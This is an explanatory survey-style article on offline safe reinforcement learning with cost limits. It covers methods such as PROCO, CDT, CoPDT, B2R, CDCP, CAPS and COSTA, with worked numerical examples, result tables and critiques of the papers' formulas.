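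OASIS generates the missing examples. A diffusion model learns from short stretches of the recordings and produces new sequences of states to match a requested cost and reward. A second network infers the action that would lead from each state to the next, and two more predict the reward and cost. BCQ-Lag, an ordinary Lagrangian method for offline learning, then trains a policy on the generated data.

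Yao and colleagues tested this on six Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with tempting data and a cost limit of 20. BCQ-Lag trained on the original data had costs between 1.96 and 5.19 times the limit. Training it on the generated data instead reduced costs to between 0.02 and 0.89 times the limit across all six tasks. The learning algorithm was the same, so the improvement came from the data.

Its reward fell in every task, only from 0.79 to 0.76 in CarCircle but from 0.76 to 0.13 in DroneRun. CPQ and COptiDICE, trained on the original data, each exceeded the cost limit in four of the six tasks.

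A learned model assigns costs to the generated steps, so OASIS shifts some of the risk of error from the critic to the data. Yao and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policy can exceed its cost limit. The bound is the combined error of the generator, the inferred actions and the trained policy, multiplied by 2*C*<sub>max</sub>/(1 − γ), where *C*<sub>max</sub> is the highest cost of a single step. With *C*<sub>max</sub> = 1 and γ = 0.99, this factor is 200, so a combined error of 0.01 allows the policy to exceed its limit by up to 2.

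### Rare costs and careful operators

Most recorded steps have no cost, even in data with many unsafe episodes. If one step in a thousand is unsafe, a model that always predicts an immediate cost of zero is right 99.9 per cent of the time. *Safe Robot Control through Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Scale Distribution Debiasing* (Li, Wang and Zhao, 2026) argues that the many zero-cost steps lead critics to underestimate cost.

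The paper's method, ARMOR, uses one network to predict reward, long-term cost and short-term cost. Rewards are much more frequent than costs, so they help the shared layers learn useful features of each state. "Multi-task" in the title refers to these three predictions, not to one policy learning several jobs, such as driving on different roads.

Li and colleagues found that in roughly half of the training steps, the predictions required conflicting updates to the shared layers. ARMOR removes the conflicting part of each update.

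ARMOR also gives extra weight to episodes within the limit, which are rare in DSRL when the limit is strict. If 10 per cent of episodes qualify and each counts five times, their share of the training weight rises to 36 per cent. ARMOR gives more weight to recorded actions that appear safe, too, when the critic predicts that a small change would make them dangerous. It stayed within its limit in most tasks but exceeded it in CarButton1, where a car-like robot has to press the right button among hazards and moving obstacles. Li and colleagues blame this on sparse data and a sharp boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour.

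Records from careful operators, by contrast, contain many safe episodes and almost no accidents. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, point out that such records can also label situations as safe when an accident is already unavoidable. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, 20 metres behind a stationary lorry, has not yet incurred any cost, but it needs 56 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If a robot's operator steps in just before a collision, the recording ends in a similar state with a cost of zero.

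Their method, PROCO (May 2026), makes up for the missing accidents with a learned simulation and a description of the danger:

1. It trains several models on the records to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. A large language model receives a description of the task and the safety rule, and writes a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the rule.
3. PROCO checks this function against up to 100 real unsafe steps, all of which it should flag. It also checks that the function flags an acceptable share of the safe records, and otherwise asks the language model to try again.
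4. Starting from recorded states, it simulates short continuations with some random variation in the actions, and keeps those in which the cost function detects a violation.
5. A critic learns from the records and these simulated violations which states lead to danger, using the most pessimistic of the models' predictions for the simulated steps.

The stricter cost function matters because prediction errors build up over a simulation. If states close to a collision already count as unsafe, PROCO needs fewer simulated steps to identify a state from which a collision is unavoidable. The reward critic trains only on the original records. When Xue and colleagues also trained it on the simulated steps, the policy earned much less reward.

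Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks after removing all the unsafe data except 100 unsafe steps per task, which they kept for the check. They added PROCO to three existing methods: LSPC, CAPS (which switches between policies), and FISOR (which aims for no violations). In the table, a cost of 1 means a total cost of 10 per episode, the most they count as safe.

| Method | Mean reward | Mean cost | Tasks within limit |
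|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |

A policy that imitated the safe records exceeded the limit in every task, with an average cost of 4.44. Removing the accidents from the data therefore does not make imitation safe, because small mistakes can take the robot into situations that the safe records don't cover.

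PROCO substantially reduced cost for all three methods but also cut their average reward by at least half. FISOR with PROCO had a normalised reward below 0.1 in nine of the 17 tasks, so its cost is probably low partly because the robots make little progress.

The results also depend on the quality of the written cost function. Safety was poor when Xue and colleagues omitted the check against real data, and it was worse with DeepSeek R1 than with o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main results therefore don't show how well PROCO would work with no unsafe examples. PROCO also isn't always worth its loss of reward. With half of the original unsafe data or less, it was much safer than FISOR alone, but with all of it, PROCO had lower cost and FISOR alone had higher reward.

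## How can one policy be given a different limit for each task?

Most offline methods require the cost limit before training. Lagrangian methods, for instance, use it whenever they update the multiplier. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this ties the policy to that limit, so a designer who trains with a limit of 20 and later wants 10 has to train again. If each combination of task and limit has its own training run, nine driving tasks with four possible limits each would take 36 runs.

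The limit can instead be an input to the policy. The designer can then set one limit for a road past a school and another for a motorway, and change either after training.

### Asking for a reward and a cost

The usual method is a form of imitation learning. The designer labels each recorded step with the reward and cost that followed it in the same episode. A network then learns to predict the recorded action from the state and the two labels. At run time, the designer enters a desired reward and cost, and the network produces the kind of action that led to such an outcome in the records. This method needs no critic or multiplier.

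In task A, every recorded decision to follow the lorry has the labels 4 and 0, and every overtake has the labels 10 and 1. A request for 4 and 0 makes the car follow, and a request for 10 and 1 makes it overtake. The designer can't enter the limit of 0.3 as the requested cost, because no recording has that cost. The cost label is for one episode, while the limit applies to an average over episodes. To get the best policy within the limit, the designer would have to request an overtake in 30 per cent of episodes and following in the rest. In a long drive with dozens of unsafe steps, some totals are near the limit, so entering it as the requested cost makes more sense.

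*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the constrained decision transformer (CDT), which works this way. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. CDT's sequence contains four items for each step: the reward still to come (*return-to-go*), the cost still to come (*cost-to-go*), the state and the action. The network reads the last few steps and predicts the next action.

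At the start of an episode, the designer sets the return-to-go to the desired reward and the cost-to-go to the limit. After each step, the program subtracts what the agent has just earned and incurred:

$$\hat R_{t+1}=\hat R_t-r_t,\qquad \hat C_{t+1}=\hat C_t-c_t .$$

Suppose a car starts with a requested reward of 300 and a limit of 20. After a step with a reward of 1.2 and a cost of 1, the policy's inputs become 298.8 and 19, so throughout the drive they show how much of the limit is left. If the car exceeds its limit, the cost-to-go becomes negative unless the program stops it at zero. No recording has a negative cost-to-go, so the network would have to extrapolate when caution matters most.

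The designer also has to decide how much reward to request. Liu and colleagues define a useful reference point, the highest reward of any recorded episode whose cost is within the limit. They compare it with the highest reward of any recorded episode whose cost is at or above the limit. For example, take four recorded drives:

| Drive | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 5 |
| 2 | 220 | 18 |
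| 3 | 300 | 40 |
| 4 | 280 | 60 |

With a limit of 20, the best drive within the limit earns 220 and the best one beyond it earns 300, a difference of −80. A learner that maximizes only reward would copy drive 3 and exceed the limit. With a limit of 45, the difference is +20, because the best drive is now within the limit. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary offline methods, which ignore cost, could earn high rewards and stay within the limit when this difference was large, but performed worse as the difference shrank.

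The comparison assumes that a policy can reliably reproduce any recorded episode, and Liu and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail when the outcome depends heavily on chance. The same problem affects the whole approach, because the labels describe how an episode turned out, which may owe as much to luck as to careful driving. Suppose overtaking in task A had a cost of 1 in only half the episodes. The other half would be labelled with a reward of 10 and a cost of 0. A policy given those labels as targets would overtake every time, because every recording with those labels shows an overtake, and its average cost would be 0.5.

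### When the two requests conflict

In the original version of task A, no action earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 0. A policy asked for both has to ignore one of the two numbers. If it ignores the reward, it follows the lorry, and if it ignores the cost, it overtakes.

Liu and colleagues observed that adding a cost-to-go to a decision transformer does little to ensure safety. One of their remedies is to relabel some safe but low-reward recordings with a higher reward. In task A, this would mean adding copies of the decision to follow, labeled with a reward of 10 and a cost of 0, so that the car follows when asked for this impossible combination.

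Xue and colleagues, whose method CoPDT builds on CDT, tested how well this works in PointButton1, a simulated navigation task in which a simple robot has to press the right button. They ran CDT with four requested rewards and four limits. Changing the requested reward considerably changed both the reward and the cost, but changing the requested limit barely affected the cost. As with CDCP without its cost condition, this is probably because high reward usually comes with high cost in the recordings.

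They also compared the two methods over a range of limits on four navigation tasks. On three of them, CDT did not adapt to the limit and badly violated strict limits.

These tests come from researchers with a competing method. Guan and colleagues, a separate group, got more favorable results with a multi-task version of CDT that they built for the nine MetaDrive tasks. Its average cost was 28.3 with a limit of 30, 22.2 with a limit of 25 and 18.5 with a limit of 20. However, if they also lowered the requested reward as they lowered the limit, that could explain the drop in cost. CDT's cost can follow the limit in some tasks, but a designer can't rely on the limit alone to control it.

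### A reward request that depends on the remaining limit

CoPDT avoids impossible requests by choosing the reward request itself. A second network learns from the recordings how much reward usually follows a given state and remaining cost. It outputs a normal distribution because recordings with the same remaining cost can have different rewards.

CoPDT draws 1,000 values from this distribution and uses a high quantile of them as the request. The 0.99 quantile, for example, is the value that 99 per cent of the draws fall below. Requesting the average would make the policy imitate mediocre episodes, and requesting a very high value would bring back the original conflict.

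The quantile falls as the agent uses up its limit. If *q*<sub>start</sub> and *q*<sub>end</sub> are its highest and lowest values and Ĉ<sub>1</sub> is the limit at the start, the rule is

$$q_t=\max\!\Big(q_{\text{start}}+(q_{\text{start}}-q_{\text{end}})\,\frac{\hat C_t-\hat C_1}{\hat C_1},\;q_{\text{end}}\Big).$$

With a start of 0.99, an end of 0.5 and 5 of 20 units left, this gives 0.99 − 0.49 × 15/20, or about 0.62.

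The preprint of the CoPDT paper has "min" where this formula has "max". The table shows the difference.

| Units left of 20 | Quantile with "max" | Quantile with "min" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −5 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

With "min", the quantile would stay at its end value until the agent exceeded its limit. Xue and colleagues write that the quantile should be larger when more of the limit remains, so they probably meant "max".

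The request also falls because the predicted reward depends on the remaining limit. Suppose the average reward predicted from the recordings is 12 when 20 units of cost remain and 7 when 5 units remain, with a standard deviation of 3 in both cases. With 20 units left, the 0.99 quantile gives a request of about 19. With 5 units left, the 0.62 quantile gives a request of about 8. Xue and colleagues used a final quantile of 0.8 in their main experiments, which would make the second request about 10.

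They also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The figures below are averages over 26 navigation and velocity tasks, with cost again divided by the limit.

| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full CoPDT | 0.38 | 1.45 |
| Quantile does not fall | 0.41 | 1.58 |
| No predicted reward request | 0.53 | 2.08 |

Predicting the request produced most of the reduction in cost, and the falling quantile added a little. Neither brought the average cost within the limit. Lowering the quantile's end value from 0.9 to 0.5 reduced the average cost only from 1.49 to 1.39 times the limit, and the reward fell from 0.39 to 0.35, but the designer can make this change after training.

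It is harder for the policy to meet a limit that no recorded episode meets. It may be able to do so by *stitching*, which means combining good parts of different episodes. If one drive incurs a cost of 12 in its first half and none in its second, and another does the reverse, both exceed a limit of 10. A policy that copies the cost-free half of each incurs no cost. *Safe Decision Transformer with Learning-Based Constraints* criticises CDT for often lacking this ability.

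Xue and colleagues removed every recording with a total cost of 10 or less from the data for eight navigation tasks, then set a limit of 10. CDT stayed within the limit in one task and CoPDT in five. CoPDT's average cost was 1.08 times the limit, against 6.65 for CDT, but its reward was less than half of CDT's. CoPDT's cost may be lower because the later part of a high-cost recording often adds little cost, so the reward predictor and the policy can learn cautious behaviour from it.

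The paper also gives a bound on how far the policy's discounted cost can exceed that of the recorded behaviour. The bound depends on three errors: one in imitating actions, and two in how the cost-to-go and return-to-go change at run time compared with the recordings. CoPDT's reward predictor should reduce the return-to-go error. But the bound multiplies the sum of the errors by 2γ/(1 − γ)², which is 19,800 at γ = 0.99. A combined error of 0.01 would allow an excess of 198, although the discounted cost can't exceed 100 when each step costs at most 1. The theorem therefore supports keeping requests realistic but doesn't guarantee a useful limit.

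### The limit as a boundary

CoPDT still uses the cost-to-go as a target to match. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a cost limit should instead be treated as an upper bound. A designer who requests a reward of 200 wants about 200, but one who sets a cost limit of 20 is equally happy with a cost of 3. Training a policy to match a cost of 20 teaches it to imitate the recordings that came close to the limit. There may be few of these recordings, and they leave no margin for error.

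Their method, Boundary-to-Region (B2R), changes the training data in two steps. It first deletes every recording whose total cost exceeds the limit κ. It then raises the cost-to-go throughout each remaining recording by the amount of the limit that the recording left unused:

$$\hat C'_t=\hat C_t+\big(\kappa-C(\tau)\big).$$

With a limit of 20, a recording with a total cost of 35 is removed. A recording with a total cost of 4 starts with a cost-to-go of 20 instead of 4. After it has incurred 3 units of cost, its cost-to-go is 17 instead of 1.

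The new label in B2R is always the limit minus the cost so far, which is also what the counter shows at run time. In CDT, a cost-to-go of 17 means during training that the recorded agent went on to incur a cost of 17, but at run time it means that the agent may still incur up to 17. The two meanings coincide only for an agent that uses its whole allowance. B2R removes this mismatch, so a recording of careful driving with a cost of 4 becomes an example of how to drive with a limit of 20.

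The deletion also reduces the conflict between the two requests, because a request for high reward can no longer lead the policy to copy a recording that exceeded the limit. An unrealistic request may still push the network beyond what it has learned.

Su and colleagues illustrate the benefit of a margin in a simplified version of MetaDrive that rewards speed and penalises any speed above 10. A policy trained only on drives at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often broke the speed limit. B2R also learned from slower drives and held a steady speed below 10. According to the abstract, B2R satisfied the constraint in 35 of 38 tasks.

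Deleting recordings by their total cost can still leave unsafe driving that had a low cost by luck. Suppose some drivers follow other cars too closely, with a cost of 0 in half of their drives and 40 in the other half. With a limit of 10, B2R deletes the drives that cost 40 and keeps the rest as examples of safe driving. A policy that imitates those drives also follows too closely, so its average cost is 20.

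B2R also gives up some flexibility, because the limit determines which recordings remain and how they are labeled, so training works for one limit at a time. Different tasks could have different limits if the designer filtered each task's recordings separately. Changing a limit later would mean filtering and training again, which CDT was designed to avoid. A policy trained for a limit of 20 could be given a starting value of 10, but during training a value of 10 meant the agent had already used half of its allowance.

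### Generating actions from noise

Guan and colleagues' method, CDCP, also imitates labelled recordings, but it uses a diffusion model instead of a transformer that predicts one action at a time. Diffusion models are good at representing several distinct ways of doing the same thing. If half the recordings show an arm passing a glass on the left and half on the right, a diffusion model can generate either movement, while a policy that outputs the average movement will hit the glass.

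CDCP generates 32 actions at once. During training, it takes a recorded sequence of 32 actions and adds random noise in up to 200 small steps. Step *k* is

$$x_k=\sqrt{1-\sigma_k}\;x_{k-1}+\sqrt{\sigma_k}\;\epsilon_k ,$$

where *x*<sub>0</sub> is the recorded sequence, ε<sub>k</sub> is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution, and σ<sub>k</sub> sets how much noise to add. By the last step, almost nothing of the original remains. The network sees a noisy sequence, the step number, the last two states, information about the task, and the reward and cost that followed in the recording. It learns to predict the noise.

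If a network can predict the noise, the program can remove it. Partway through adding noise, the program might have halved a recorded acceleration of 0.8 to 0.4 and added a noise value of −0.5 multiplied by 0.87, which gives about −0.03. If the network correctly predicts −0.5, the program can subtract the scaled noise and double the result to recover 0.8.

To choose an action at run time, CDCP starts from pure noise and removes a little of it in each of 200 steps. Each step also adds fresh noise, which CDCP scales down to keep the result close to sequences that are likely under the network's learned distribution. The agent carries out the first of the sequence's 32 actions, observes the new state and generates a new sequence.

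The requested reward and cost steer this process through *classifier-free guidance*. During training, the program sometimes hides the reward and cost labels, so the network also learns what recorded agents do in general. At run time, CDCP compares predictions with and without the labels and exaggerates the difference. Guan and colleagues write the combined prediction as

$$\hat\epsilon=g\,\big[\epsilon_R+\epsilon_C\big]+(1-2g)\,\epsilon_\varnothing ,$$

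where ε<sub>R</sub> is the network's prediction given only the requested reward, ε<sub>C</sub> is its prediction given only the requested cost, ε<sub>∅</sub> is its prediction given neither, and *g* is the strength of the guidance. Each step of noise removal therefore needs three predictions, which makes 600 for every action.

Rearranging the terms shows what the formula does, and the paper's appendix gives the same form:

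$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+g\,(\epsilon_R-\epsilon_\varnothing)+g\,(\epsilon_C-\epsilon_\varnothing).$$

The first bracket is the change the reward request makes to the prediction, and the second is the change the cost request makes. Both have the weight *g*, so the cost has no built-in priority.

Suppose the model would choose an acceleration of 0 without any request, and that at *g* = 1 the reward request adds 3 and the cost request subtracts 1. The car accelerates at 2. If the designer doubles *g* to enforce the limit more strictly, and both effects double, the car accelerates at 4. With separate weights of 1 for reward and 4 for cost, it would decelerate at 1. The designer can still shift the balance without changing the published formula by requesting less reward or a lower cost. But CDCP's reward request is a fixed fraction of the highest reward in the task and does not fall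 as the car uses up its limit, so the two requests can conflict in the way CoPDT was designed to prevent.

The derivation of the formula is weak. It assumes that the remaining reward and the remaining cost are independent once the actions, states and task are known. But in the MetaDrive recordings, an aggressive driver tends to collect both more reward and more cost for the rest of the drive. Knowing the next 32 actions doesn't remove this correlation, because they don't determine what happens afterwards. The derivation then introduces *g* by raising a product of probability ratios to the power *g*, on the grounds that 1 to any power is 1. If those ratios equalled 1, the requests would have no effect on the actions. The formula is better understood as a practical technique to be judged by experiments.

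The description of the training also has two inconsistencies. The first concerns a probability that Guan and colleagues set to 0.8. In their loss function it is the chance of showing the reward and cost labels, but in their text it is the chance of hiding them. They tried values from 0.2 to 0.8 and found that raising the probability at first increased reward and reduced cost. Showing the labels more often would plausibly have this effect, so the loss function is more likely to be right. The second inconsistency is that the program shows or hides both labels together, whereas the guidance formula requires predictions with only one of them, which a network trained exactly as described would never have learned to make.

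### Turning a limit into a request

CDCP scales its cost request by the highest cost in the task, *C*<sub>max</sub>, and a correction factor, η. With κ for the limit and *C*<sub>p</sub> for the cost so far, the formula in the paper is

$$\eta\,\frac{\kappa}{C_{\max}}\,(\kappa-C_p).$$

This appears to contain a slip, since it multiplies the limit by the remaining limit. With a limit of 25, a highest cost of 85 and no cost so far, it gives 7.4η. Guan and colleagues describe the request as the ratio of the desired cost to the highest cost, which suggests

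$$\eta\,\frac{\kappa-C_p}{C_{\max}}.$$

This version gives 0.29η at the start and 0.18η once the car has incurred a cost of 10.

No single correction factor η is right for every timing of costs, because the training labels discount future costs but the limit and the highest cost are undiscounted totals. If a cost of 25 is spread evenly over 1,000 steps, its discounted value at the start is about 2.5, so η should be about 0.1. If the same cost occurs within the next few steps, discounting hardly reduces it, so η should be close to 1. The training labels also scale up the remaining cost as fewer steps remain, doubling it halfway through the episode, but the run-time formula does not.

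The requested cost is therefore only loosely related to the actual cost, and the designer has to find a correction factor by running the policy or estimating it some other way. In MetaDrive, the calibration worked well on average. Without retraining, CDCP's mean cost was 29.3 with a limit of 30, 23.1 with a limit of 25, and 19.9 with a limit of 20. The same factor might not suit tasks in which costs occur in bursts.

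Guan and colleagues also claim that a cost request of zero turns the limit on the total into a state-wise constraint. The arithmetic is correct, because non-negative costs sum to zero only if each is zero. But the request only steers the model towards recordings with no further cost and does not prevent the car from incurring any. CDCP still incurred some cost with a limit of zero.

### Switching between policies

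Constraint-adaptive policy switching (CAPS), a method from Chemingui and colleagues, works with existing offline algorithms. It trains several policies that share part of a network but balance reward and cost differently. At each state, it chooses the policy with the highest expected future reward among those that satisfy the current cost constraint. CAPS uses the limit only for this choice and not in the network, so the designer can change the limit at any time.

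Switching between policies can also achieve results that no single penalty weight could in the small tasks. Imagine a longer version of task A with ten lorries, a limit of 3 for the whole drive, and two policies, one that always overtakes and one that always follows. If the cost estimate for each policy assumes that the car will keep to that policy, always overtaking has an expected cost of 10 at the start. This exceeds the limit, so the car follows the first seven lorries. With three lorries left, overtaking has an expected cost of 3, so the car switches and overtakes all three. It uses exactly its limit, which neither policy would have done alone.

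CAPS works only if its estimates of future cost are accurate, whereas CDT, B2R and CDCP do not depend on such estimates in the same way. It therefore shares the cost critics' bias towards options whose cost is underestimated, though it has only a few policies to choose from. If the recordings contain hardly any accidents, the estimates may be too low for all the policies at once. That may be why CAPS exceeded its limit in nearly every task in PROCO's experiments with most of the unsafe data removed.

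## How does the policy recognise the task and its costs?

A cost limit sets how much cost a policy may incur, but not which events count towards it. Xue and colleagues trained CoPDT on two velocity tasks in which the same simulated four-legged robot earns more reward the faster it runs. The tasks differ only in the speed above which each step has a cost of 1, which is 2.57 in the first and 2.62 in the second. The robot's sensors give the same readings in both. At a steady speed of 2.60, every step therefore incurs a cost in the first task but not in the second.

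A policy that confuses the two tasks applies the wrong constraint. If it treats the first task as the second, it may run at 2.60 and far exceed its limit. The opposite mistake only makes the robot slightly slower than necessary.

When the agent faces only tasks it was trained on, a number for each task is enough to tell them apart. Jiayi Guan and colleagues, who introduced CDCP, use this approach for several of the methods they compare with CDCP. A small network turns the task's number into a vector, which becomes part of the state. But a number gives the network no information about a task that was absent from training. Many methods therefore give the policy a *prompt*, extra information about the task such as a description or a recording of an expert doing it.

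### Why a short recording reveals little

An earlier method, Prompt-DT, uses a short segment of a recording to identify tasks that differ in reward. This works less well for costs, because most steps have no cost. Suppose an episode of 1,000 steps contains ten unsafe ones. If they are scattered at random, a segment of 20 steps has about an 82 per cent chance of containing no unsafe steps. If all ten come in a row, as they might when a car scrapes along a barrier, the chance rises to 97 per cent.

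Even a complete recording may not help if the expert is careful, because the policy can learn less about what is dangerous when the expert incurs few costs. For example, a robot that never runs faster than 2.50 has no cost under either threshold, so its recording fits both tasks equally well.

Xue and colleagues tested whether a short segment of an expert's recording helps a policy identify its task. They built two versions of CDT for 26 navigation and velocity tasks. One had only its own recent steps to identify the task, and the other also received the segment. Adding the segment raised the number of tasks within the cost limit from five to seven, but the average cost also rose slightly, from 4.20 to 4.38 times the limit.

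### Separate networks for safe and unsafe steps

CoPDT instead reads a whole expert recording and sorts its steps by cost. One network, *p*<sub>s</sub>, processes the steps without a cost, and another, *p*<sub>u</sub>, processes the steps with one. The task's code *z* is the average of their outputs over the *T* steps of the recording:

$$z=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\mathbf{1}(c_t=0)\,p_s(s_t,a_t,r_t)+\mathbf{1}(c_t=1)\,p_u(s_t,a_t,r_t)\Big].$$

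The cost *c*<sub>t</sub> determines which network processes the step, but is not an input to either network. A recording at a steady 2.60 therefore goes entirely through *p*<sub>u</sub> in the first velocity task and through *p*<sub>s</sub> in the second, so the same movements produce different codes.

To make the codes informative, training adds three more networks, which use *z* to predict the next state, the reward and the cost of a recorded action. If the same action has different costs in two tasks, the networks can't predict both correctly from a single code. After this stage, the two encoding networks stay fixed, and the policy receives *z* as an input.

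The formula has two weaknesses. Ten unsafe steps in a recording of 1,000 make up only 1 per cent of the average, so *p*<sub>u</sub> needs large outputs to affect the code much. If the expert incurs no cost, *p*<sub>u</sub> contributes nothing, and the code depends only on how the expert behaved.

Xue and colleagues checked whether CoPDT's encoder responds to costs or only to behaviour. They ran the same policy in two navigation tasks with different cost functions, so that the movements would be alike. CoPDT's encoder separated the two tasks, but an ordinary encoder with one network for all steps did not.

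They also measured the effect on the trained policy. The table gives their results for each type of task as the average cost divided by the limit.

| Version of CoPDT | 16 navigation tasks | 10 velocity tasks | All 26 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.97 | 2.20 | 1.45 |
| One network for all steps | 0.95 | 2.63 | 1.60 |
| No encoder | 1.11 | 6.44 | 3.16 |

Some kind of encoder clearly helps in the velocity tasks, where two tasks for the same robot differ only in the speed threshold. The evidence for separate networks is weaker, because about 90 per cent of their overall advantage over a single network comes from one task with the four-legged robot. In that task, the cost was 4.89 times the limit with separate networks and 8.45 times the limit with a single network.

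### Descriptions and examples

CDCP's prompt has two parts. The first is a text description of the road type and traffic density, which BERT, an existing language model, converts into numbers. The second is a sequence of 20 states and actions from an expert who stayed within the cost limit. According to Guan and colleagues, the text gives the general character of the task, and the sequence shows which actions suit which states. CDCP draws a new sequence at every step of a drive, so one unrepresentative sequence has little lasting effect.

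Neither part contains any costs. This is acceptable for the nine MetaDrive tasks, which share one definition of cost. But the two parts would not distinguish the two velocity tasks unless the text stated the threshold or it could be inferred from the expert's speed. An obvious extension is to state the constraint in the text, but the language model's output would then have to distinguish "2.57" from "2.62", and the policy would have to learn what the difference means.

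Removing the whole prompt lowered CDCP's reward and pushed its average cost slightly over the limit. The experiment does not show whether removing the text or the example caused this. The effect may be modest because a car's distance readings already provide much information about the road and traffic.

### Finding the task by trying it

COSTA works without an expert recording of the new task, so its policy has to identify the task from its own experience. It is therefore important that the encoder uses cost information. Cong Guan and colleagues point out that recorded behaviour differs between tasks because the constraints differ. As a result, an encoder can learn to recognise a task by how its recorded agents moved, and fail when a new agent moves differently.

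COSTA prevents this by changing the cost labels. It first trains a model for each task to predict whether a given step has a cost. It then builds two kinds of training example for the encoder:

1. It keeps a recording's movements but replaces the costs with those another task would assign. The encoder should give this version a *different* code from the original.
2. It takes a recording from another task and replaces its costs with those the original task would assign. The encoder should give this version a *similar* code to the original.

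If *z* is the original code, and *z*<sub>neg</sub> and *z*<sub>pos</sub> are the codes of these two versions in order, training minimises

$$\lVert z-z_{\text{pos}}\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{\lVert z-z_{\text{neg}}\rVert^2+\epsilon},$$

where λ sets the balance between the two terms and ε prevents division by zero. This is *contrastive learning*, which trains a network by comparing examples. A recording at speed 2.60 is useful here, because changing the threshold changes its costs. A recording at 2.50 is not, because both thresholds give it the same costs and the encoder receives two identical inputs. Errors in the cost models also make the comparisons less useful, so Guan and colleagues reduce the weight of this training term when those errors are large.

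COSTA's encoder learns how much weight to give each step, whereas CoPDT's weights all steps equally. In principle, a single unsafe step can therefore dominate COSTA's code for a long recording.

At deployment, COSTA starts with up to ten saved codes from each training task. It runs the policy with these codes in the new task and stops a run when its total cost exceeds the threshold. It then scores each run as follows, where *R* is the reward, *C* is the cost, κ is the limit, and ε<sub>1</sub> is a small allowance:

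$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}R & \text{if } R\ge\delta \text{ and } C\le\kappa+\epsilon_1\\-C & \text{if } R\ge\delta \text{ and } C>\kappa+\epsilon_1\\-K & \text{if } R<\delta\end{cases}$$

The number *K* is larger than any possible cost, so a run with a reward below δ always scores worst. This excludes runs in which the robot stands still, which incur no cost but provide no information about the constraint. The encoder identifies the task from the runs with the best scores.

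Suppose there are two saved codes, the first from a task with a speed threshold of 1.0 and the second from a task with a threshold of 2.0. In a new task with a threshold of 2.0, both codes keep the robot within the limit, but the second is selected because it earns more reward. If the new threshold is 1.0, the second code makes the robot run too fast, so its score is negative and the first code is selected.

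The trials can themselves be dangerous. With ten training tasks, ten codes each and a limit of 10, COSTA could incur a cost of about 1,000 before it settles on a task. This does no harm in simulation, where Guan and colleagues report that COSTA outperformed all the methods they compared it with on robots. A car on a public road can't safely run such trials, because it would have to break the rules to identify them.

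### Several known costs at once

A policy that receives all its constraints may still need to identify which matters most at the moment. To address this, the CORMA method of Ni and colleagues trains one network per constraint to predict a distribution over realistic rewards, given how much of that constraint's limit remains. Another network, the *router*, takes the state and the remaining share of every limit as input and gives each prediction a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. CORMA raises each predicted distribution to the power of its weight, multiplies them together, and draws the reward request from the product.

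For example, suppose the network for collisions predicts a reward of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the network for speeding predicts 200 with a standard deviation of 20. With equal weights, the combined prediction has a mean of 120, which is closer to 100 because the collision prediction is more certain. If the router gives collisions a weight of 0.9, the mean falls to about 103.

The combination is a compromise, so the request may not suit the strictest constraint. In the example, both requests are above 100, the collision network's estimate of a typical value. The result depends on whether the router learns to give enough weight to a nearly exhausted limit.

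CORMA also replaces the transformer with Mamba, a type of network whose computing time grows in proportion to the length of its input. A transformer's computing time grows with the square of the length, and each extra constraint lengthens the input by one item per step. Ni and colleagues report 37 per cent less delay in choosing an action than with transformer-based methods, and better performance on combinations of limits absent from training. But CORMA only handles constraints defined in advance, so a new kind of cost would need a new network and recordings labelled with that cost.

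### Inferring a constraint from what experts avoid

Sometimes the costs are unlabelled. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) infers the constraint from experts who already respect it. Its example is a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whatever job it is doing. The method assumes that the reward for each job is known. If an expert passes up an action that would have earned more reward, the action is probably forbidden.

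Recordings from one task often fit several possible constraints. Suppose an expert in task A always follows the lorry, although overtaking would earn 6 more reward. The expert may be avoiding a close pass, but a ban on using the left lane would explain the recording equally well. If the same expert uses the left lane to make a turn in a second task, that rules out a ban on the lane but not a ban on close passes.

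Kim and colleagues explain that learners with only one task tend to choose needlessly strict constraints, which forbid everything the expert did not do. Their multi-task method looks for a single constraint *c* that fits the experts in all *K* tasks:

$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_K}\;\max_{\lambda_1,\ldots,\lambda_K\ge 0}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_k^E,\,r_k-\lambda_k c)-J(\pi_k,\,r_k-\lambda_k c)\Big].$$

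Here π<sub>k</sub><sup>E</sup> is the expert's policy in task *k*, π<sub>k</sub> is the learner's, and *J*(π, *f*) is the average total of *f* over an episode. The algorithm repeatedly trains a policy for each task to earn as much reward as the current constraint allows, then chooses the constraint that best separates these policies from the experts. It chooses only from constraints that every expert satisfies, so each new task can rule out some that were too strict.

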